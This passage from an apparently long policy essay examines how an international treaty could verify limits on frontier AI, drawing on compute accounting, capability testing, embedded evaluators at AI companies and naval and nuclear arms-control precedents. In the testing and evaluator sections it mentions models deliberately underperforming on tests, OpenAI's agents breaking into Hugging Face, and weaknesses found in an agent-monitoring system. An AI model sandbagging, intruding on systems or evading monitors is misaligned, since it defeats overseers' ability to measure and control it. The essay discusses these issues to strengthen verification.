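16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²⁴/(7.9 × 10¹⁵) = 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

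An inspector who finds no unmonitored cluster larger than this can infer that nobody has completed a banned run on a single unmonitored cluster in the past year. But a government that hid ten such clusters and could train one model across all of them would finish a banned run in about five months. If the Oxford team's assumption about distant data centres is correct, a limit on the size of each cluster no longer guarantees a limit on each training run.

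Better algorithms also weaken the link. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret developer that needs 48 months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP would finish sooner by waiting a year to start. Eight months of computing would then match what 10²⁴ FLOP would have produced at the outset, so the project would take 20 months in total. Inspectors can't track ideas by serial number, so they would have to enforce the draft's restrictions on research with interviews and whistleblowers.

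For a large declared site, inspectors need an estimate of the work itself, and this is a product of the kind that multiplies errors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time

Suppose 1,000 H100s ran for 30 days. If they worked at 50 per cent of peak speed, the run used 1.28 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was illegal, but at 30 per cent it used 0.77 × 10²⁴ and was legal. An inspector may know the exact number of chips and the dates and still be unable to tell whether the run was legal.

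A counting rule could settle the doubt by assuming that every chip always runs at peak speed. The developer could then use 1,000 H100s for only about 12 days before reaching the limit. It would have to give up some training that would otherwise be legal, but the parties would no longer have to argue about the efficiency of its software.

Inspectors can also check a developer's account of what it trained. Developers normally save copies of a model at intervals during training. If a developer also kept the data it used between copies, inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether each one reproduces the next saved copy. If a developer had falsified ten of a run's 1,000 stretches, inspectors who reran 100 would have about a 65 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the ten. Even a perfect match proves only that the declared run was genuine. To rule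 out an undeclared run, inspectors must also account for the time the chips spent on other work, such as running finished models for customers.

### Testing a capability score

A limit on a capability score would require inspectors to examine the model. An owner could submit a weaker version for testing and use a stronger one elsewhere, so inspectors would also have to check that the copy in use was identical to the copy they tested. They could do this by comparing the two copies' digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from all the model's parameters.

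Verifiers would also need good access to the model. For the test of Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, another version without safety restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. A standard chatbot account would have provided only the final model, and a model that refuses dangerous requests could appear less capable than it is.

An evaluator can have extensive access to a model without verifying compliance. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it, and used five tasks to find out whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research at the company. METR stated that it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

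The harness belongs in the treaty for the same reason as the weights. Otherwise, the parties could agree on the model and the questions and still get very different results, as Astra's puzzle scores showed. They would have to specify the software, the tools, the time and spending allowed, and how to treat cheating. They would also have to decide how to revise these terms when someone wrote a better harness.

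Test questions must stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to get them wrong. But the developer also wants to keep its model secret, and whoever runs the test normally sees both the questions and the model. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly checked data centre, which would solve this if both sides trusted it. Otherwise, inspectors would have to treat every question as public once they had used it.

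That would make secret questions scarce, and a score based on few questions is imprecise. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. This error corresponds to about 2.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for WeirdML, whose scores rise slowly with ability, and about one point for ARC-AGI. Inspectors would need 400 questions to halve either error.

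The hardest condition to meet is confidence that the model has shown its full ability. A high score proves that a model can do something, but a low score may mean that it can't, that the testers did not know how to get the best from it, or that the owner or the model deliberately held something back. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance among the open problems of model evaluation. Arms inspectors had an easier task because a missile cannot deliberately hide its own warheads. Inspectors of AI models can put more effort into the tests, compare the result with those of models that used similar training compute, and ask for the training records. These steps reduce the doubt but do not remove it.

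Researchers who test AI models share this caution. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave outside the tested setting. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel added that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

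One proposal would avoid the harness altogether. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure that could help to pace AI development. A base model is a model before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Inspectors could compute this from any text the model has not seen, with no tools or scoring judgements. Comparing models that divide text into tokens differently would require a common unit, such as error per letter. The measure would also not capture what later training adds, including most of the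 skill in long reasoning behind current record results.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to try something closer to inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. The signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported.

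Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

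The arrangement with METR goes further. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval before it can publish.

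OpenAI followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to what each evaluation needs. The terms vary:

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the limits |
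|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards | Six people for four months; agreed scope |
| Goodfire | Internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

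Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse Transluce's requests for more information. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

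Critics consider this a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the team members and chooses which employees they may speak to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That omission would be decisive for a treaty, because the purpose of verification is to check whether a party keeps its commitments. The terms may improve, since OpenAI has described these as first-phase assessments and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

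Time and staff may limit evaluators as much as access does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The records may also be unreliable. METR reports that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Inspectors who relied on logs from such a system would be exposed to the same weaknesses.

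The most informative results so far come from Anthropic, where METR had already reviewed risk reports before the September pledge. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A rival government could not accept a score without seeing that evidence, and Anthropic could hardly show it to one.

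More access did not remove the uncertainty either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could respond to that finding with extra caution, but two governments that had agreed to a cap would have to decide whether one of them had broken it.

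## Limits that avoid a single index

Most arms treaties contain no composite index. Their negotiators used other methods, which either leave open how much one kind of weapon counts against another or settle it only for a small part of the agreement. These methods have drawbacks too, usually because they limit the parties' freedom to choose their forces or give power to whoever applies the rules.

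### A ceiling for each category

The simplest method is a separate ceiling for each category, as in the five classes of the CFE Treaty. In a hypothetical case, state A owns 100 of weapon X and 20 of weapon Y, and state B owns 55 of each. If both accept ceilings of 55 X and 20 Y, A scraps 45 X and B scraps 35 Y, and neither has to say what a Y is worth. But both end up with the same mix of weapons, which may suit neither. Unequal ceilings would let each keep its own mix, but the negotiators would again need a private exchange rate, as in Lippert's trade of tanks for aircraft.

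The London Naval Treaty of 1930, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, set these ceilings in tons:

| Category | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
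| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan had wanted 70 per cent. It got only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, but equality in submarines brought its total to just under 70 per cent. Each government could therefore quote the figure its public would like best, which a single index would not have allowed.

Limiting each category separately made the treaty rigid. In letters exchanged after the signing, the three governments agreed that a navy could replace an old cruiser only with another of the same sub-category. The treaty also regulated the mix of ships within categories, and no more than 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage could be in ships above 1,500 tons.

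Every category also needs a boundary, and designers build right up to the limit. The treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan designed the *Chidori* class of torpedo boats to qualify for that exemption and armed them so heavily that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934. In *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, Hall (1982) concludes that the breakdown of the naval treaties showed how vulnerable such a system is if it leaves out some regions and technologies.

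Governments could also make their forces alike, so that a simple count would be enough to compare them. During the nuclear talks of the 1980s, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay in Time, suggested that both superpowers replace their arsenals over ten years with a small number of single-warhead missiles, perhaps as few as 500 each. Each side could still choose between silos and mobile launchers. The parties would no longer need to compare a missile with ten warheads to one with three, but they would have to rebuild their forces to suit the measure.

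### Totals, sublimits and transfers

A total with freedom to mix gives back some of the choice that category ceilings remove. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers. Within that total, it set three sublimits, each inside the one before:

- 1,320 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles
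- 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads
- 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads

A total is still an index in which every item has a weight of one, but sublimits reduce the harm if that weight is wrong. Suppose a treaty allows 110 weapons in any mix of types X and Y, a state holds 55 of each, and one Y becomes worth two X. The state's force is worth 165 X, and converting everything to Y would raise that to 220, a gain of a third. If the treaty also limited Y to 60, the best mix would be 50 X and 60 Y, worth 170, a gain of only 3 per cent.

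The *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* of 1935 limited the German navy to 35 per cent of British tonnage. It also required any increase in one category of ship to come with a corresponding reduction in others, presumably ton for ton, since the agreement measured everything in tons.

Limited transfers are a more cautious way to loosen category ceilings. Stimson had wanted the yardstick to govern such transfers, and his published telegram of July 1929 allowed for different weights in different categories. The London Treaty kept the transfers but dropped the yardstick. A navy could move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the receiving category's allowance. The treaty gave no conversion factor, so a ton of light cruiser counted the same as a ton of destroyer.

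The United States could therefore add 14,350 tons to its light cruisers, enough for two ships of about 7,000 tons, by giving up nine or ten destroyers of 1,500 tons. If a ton of light cruiser was really worth 1.5 tons of destroyer, the transfer would have raised the combined strength of the two categories by about 2 per cent. Converting the whole destroyer allowance would have raised it by about 21 per cent. The treaty's heavy-for-light swap, at 15,166 tons per ship, applied to only three cruisers, which limited the effect of any error in that rate. Negotiators can accept a rough exchange rate more easily if they also limit how much can be exchanged at that rate.

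### Package trades

Negotiators can also trade concessions without measuring them on one scale. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit on its capital ships of 60 per cent of the American tonnage, while the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Each government needed only to prefer the whole package to no agreement, so the delegations did not have to calculate how many tons of battleship a fortified harbour was worth.

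Trager (2024) writes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that settlements after major wars involve so many issues that the parties always trade some for others. The talks also reveal what each side would fight for and what it considers less important, and he thinks this experience shapes later expectations much more than the documents do. But negotiators have a reason to bluff, because a delegation that gives up a base easily shows that it would have accepted less in return.

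A package gives the parties no unit for checking later whether the bargain is still fair. One party's withdrawal can also end all of its limits at once. When Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty, it released itself from the tonnage ratio and the other two powers from their promise about bases.

### One side values, the other side chooses

When two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. Singer (1963), in *A bargaining model for disarmament negotiations*, applied this rule to weapons because he thought ordinary talks could not cope with thousands of different classes. Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, developed a more detailed version in the 1980s. Spencer (1985), in *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries*, describes the procedure:

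1. Each state lists its nuclear weapons and gives each one a percentage of the arsenal's total military value. The percentages add up to 100.
2. The states agree on the size of a round, such as 1 per cent. Each chooses weapons of that total value from the other's list, and the owner dismantles them.
3. Each state revalues its remaining weapons before the next round.

Salter expected both sides to feel that they had gained. An accurate missile suited to a surprise attack frightens the rival more than it reassures its owner, while a submarine missile kept for retaliation does the opposite. Each side will therefore put a low value on the weapons its rival most wants to remove.

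Suppose A owns 100 each of silo missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, and a round is 3 per cent:

| A's weapons | Share of A's military value | Share of the threat B feels | Number B can choose for 3% | Threat this removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 20% | 50% | 15 | 7.5% |
| Submarine missiles | 50% | 20% | 6 | 1.2% |
| Bombers | 30% | 30% | 10 | 3% |

B chooses 15 silo missiles. A gives up 3 per cent of its strength by its own estimate, while B estimates that the threat from A falls by 7.5 per cent. If B's arsenal is similar, A gains in the same way from B's cuts.

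This result does not depend on the particular numbers. If A declares its values honestly, it loses exactly 3 per cent whatever B chooses. Both columns add up to 100, so some type of weapon must have a share of the threat at least as large as its share of the declared value. By choosing that type, B can always remove at least 3 per cent of the threat, apart from rounding.

A might be tempted to lie. The next table shows what B would choose if A's true values stayed the same:

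| Values A declares for silo missiles, submarine missiles and bombers | B chooses | A's true loss | Threat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 30 (honest) | 15 silo missiles | 3% | 7.5% |
| 50, 30, 20 | 15 bombers | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 45, 10, 45 | 30 submarine missiles | 15% | 6% |
| 42, 24, 34 | 7 silo missiles | 1.4% | 3.5% |

In the second row, A overvalues its silo missiles to protect them. It then has to undervalue something else, and B takes bombers worth 4.5 per cent. In the third row, A pretends that its submarine missiles matter little, perhaps to hide its reliance on them, and loses 30 of them.

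The last row shows a problem with Salter's scheme. If A knows what B fears, it can set its declared values close to B's and lose less than half of what it would lose by declaring honestly. B still sees the threat fall by more than the agreed 3 per cent, so it may not object. Lying therefore backfires only on a state that does not know its rival's fears well, so good intelligence would be an advantage in these talks too.

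Secrecy also affects the lists, because B cannot choose a weapon it does not know about. Spencer quotes Salter's answer that the steps are too small to upset the balance and that either side can stop if it suspects cheating. This limits the loss from any one round, but a fixed secret stock matters more as the declared one shrinks. If each round removes 1 per cent of the remaining declared stock, that stock halves after 69 rounds, and a hidden reserve equal to 10 per cent of the original stock would then equal 20 per cent of what was left. The value lists are also sensitive, since a rival could infer from them which weapons a state's war plans depend on.

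The scheme works worst for weapons that depend on one another. If ten missile launchers need one radar and each of the 11 items has a declared value of 1 per cent, B can take the radar for 1 per cent and disable equipment worth 11 per cent. Peter Lewis proposed an extension in which states would group their forces into packages, so A could put the radar and launchers together. But B could not choose that package in a 1 per cent round because it would be worth 11 per cent, and A could not package a command system that serves its whole arsenal.

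Lewis meant the packages mainly to let many countries take part. If 100 nations each divided their forces into 10,000 packages and every nation chose one package from each of the others, each would lose 99 packages, or about 1 per cent. He also saw an advantage in having disputes over the weapons' values take place within each government, where a president can settle them. This leaves countries less to negotiate with each other, although the armed service that loses the argument may still oppose the treaty.

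Diplomats have also applied the cake rule to seabed mining, an example given in Macmillan's textbook chapter *Divide-and-Choose*. Under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, an applicant proposes two areas of equal estimated value, and an international authority reserves one for the benefit of developing countries. The choice leaves the areas' values roughly unchanged, which is often not true of weapons.

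Salter's procedure also cannot create parity. If A starts twice as strong as B and both lose 1 per cent a round, A stays twice as strong. Chalmers (1991) notes in *Reciprocal Disarmament* that no treaty can quantify every significant aspect of military strength, and a divide-and-choose list also leaves out training and morale. The method suits two states that can accept their present balance and want to reduce all their weapons.

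### Several triggers or a list of criteria

Limits on AI models could also avoid a composite score. A single threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, gives developers the most discretion because they may build any model below it, including a small one that is dangerous in one field.

A treaty could instead set thresholds on several measures and control any model that crossed at least one. The measures might be training compute, a score on a test of cyberattack skills and a score on a test of biological knowledge. A low result on one would not offset a high result on another, so the parties would not have to agree on how to convert between them. The US chip rules of October 2023 worked in a similar way, with alternative tests of speed and performance density.

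More triggers catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Suppose each of three triggers catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly catches 10 per cent of harmless ones, with independent errors:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 1 − 0.3³ = 97% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27% |
| All three together | 0.7³ = 34% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |

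Real tests overlap, so a second or third trigger would usually change these figures less. Using several triggers shifts discretion from the developer to the negotiators who choose the tests and the evaluators who run them. For example, an evaluator could cause a model to exceed a threshold by picking a better harness.

The EU's AI Act adds a list of criteria to its compute threshold. Annex XIII sets out what the European Commission must consider before it applies the stricter rules to a model below the threshold:

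- its number of parameters
- the size or quality of its training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- its results on tests, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- its number of registered end-users

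The annex gives no weights, and the Commission does not have to find that a model meets every criterion. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. This leaves most of the discretion to the Commission, which in effect applies an index whose weights it can change from one model to the next. Developers cannot design a model to fall just below a line they don't know, but they also have difficulty predicting how the rule will apply, though they can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

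European companies and governments already accept the Commission's authority and can challenge it in court. The United States and China have no comparable body that both would trust to weigh seven criteria. They would probably find it easier to accept a treaty with several published triggers, even though these would cover more harmless models.

### Changing the measure later

Any of these limits can go out of date. The London Treaty required its parties to meet in 1935 to write a replacement, but its provisions were not to restrict the positions they could take there. Japan left the conference, and the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which the United States, Britain and France signed, set no ceilings on total tonnage.

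Another clause let the three parties raise their limits, but not lower them, without a new conference. If a navy outside the cruiser limits, such as France's, built enough new ships to threaten one of the parties, that party could raise its own ceiling and the others could raise theirs by the same proportion. If Britain had raised its destroyer limit by 30,000 tons, or 20 per cent, the United States could have raised its own by 30,000 tons and Japan by 21,100.

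Changing an exchange rate is harder. Suppose A and B are each capped at 130 points, with each X worth 1 point and each Y worth 1.5. A holds 100 X and 20 Y, while B has cut its force to 55 X and 50 Y, so both are at the cap. If they then agree that a Y is worth 2 points, A's score rises to 140 and B's to 155. A new common cap of 140 would force B to scrap weapons again. Separate caps of 140 for A and 155 for B would let both keep their existing forces, and the new rate would apply to any later substitutions. But A's government would have to explain to its legislature why B's cap was now higher.

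The EU lets the Commission amend the compute threshold and Annex XIII unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Rival states would hardly give an outside body that much power. They would also have to decide when to relax a limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines that decision for an agreement between NATO's members and China that caps training compute. It reviews treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most regulate only how a state may leave.

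Finke rates seven possible arrangements on four qualities. Accuracy means that a condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, and precedent means that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties:

| Quality | Rated high | Rated medium | Rated low | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better preparedness | No condition at all; a period without AI incidents; a joint world AI project | A set expiry date; withdrawal after extraordinary events | Conditions to be written later |
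| Verifiability | No condition at all; a set expiry date; a period without AI incidents; a joint world AI project | Better preparedness | Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Conditions to be written later |
| Respect for sovereignty | Withdrawal after extraordinary events; conditions to be written later | A set expiry date; a period without AI incidents; better preparedness | No condition at all; a joint world AI project | – |
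| Precedent | A set expiry date | No condition at all; withdrawal after extraordinary events; conditions to be written later | A period without AI incidents; a joint world AI project; better preparedness | – |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. It gets the best mark for accuracy, which Finke considers the most important quality, but nobody yet knows how to measure preparedness. Parties could also manipulate some of these conditions. For example, a company or state that wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause incidents.

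He therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

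Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest build so far took about four months, so a party could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

Five years of restrictions would give the parties time to learn what safe development requires. But if the agreement ends unless its parties renew it, a government that wants it to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. If the limits instead continued until all parties agreed to relax them, a single government could keep them in place, and others might be less willing to sign.

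Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under a fixed compute limit. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency rises sixfold a year, which would compound to a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776, over five years. A model trained within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one that would have needed nearly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the parties signed. Even at a threefold yearly gain, the figure would be about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the EU's present threshold. A five-year agreement would therefore need a rule for lowering the limit as well as conditions for raising it.
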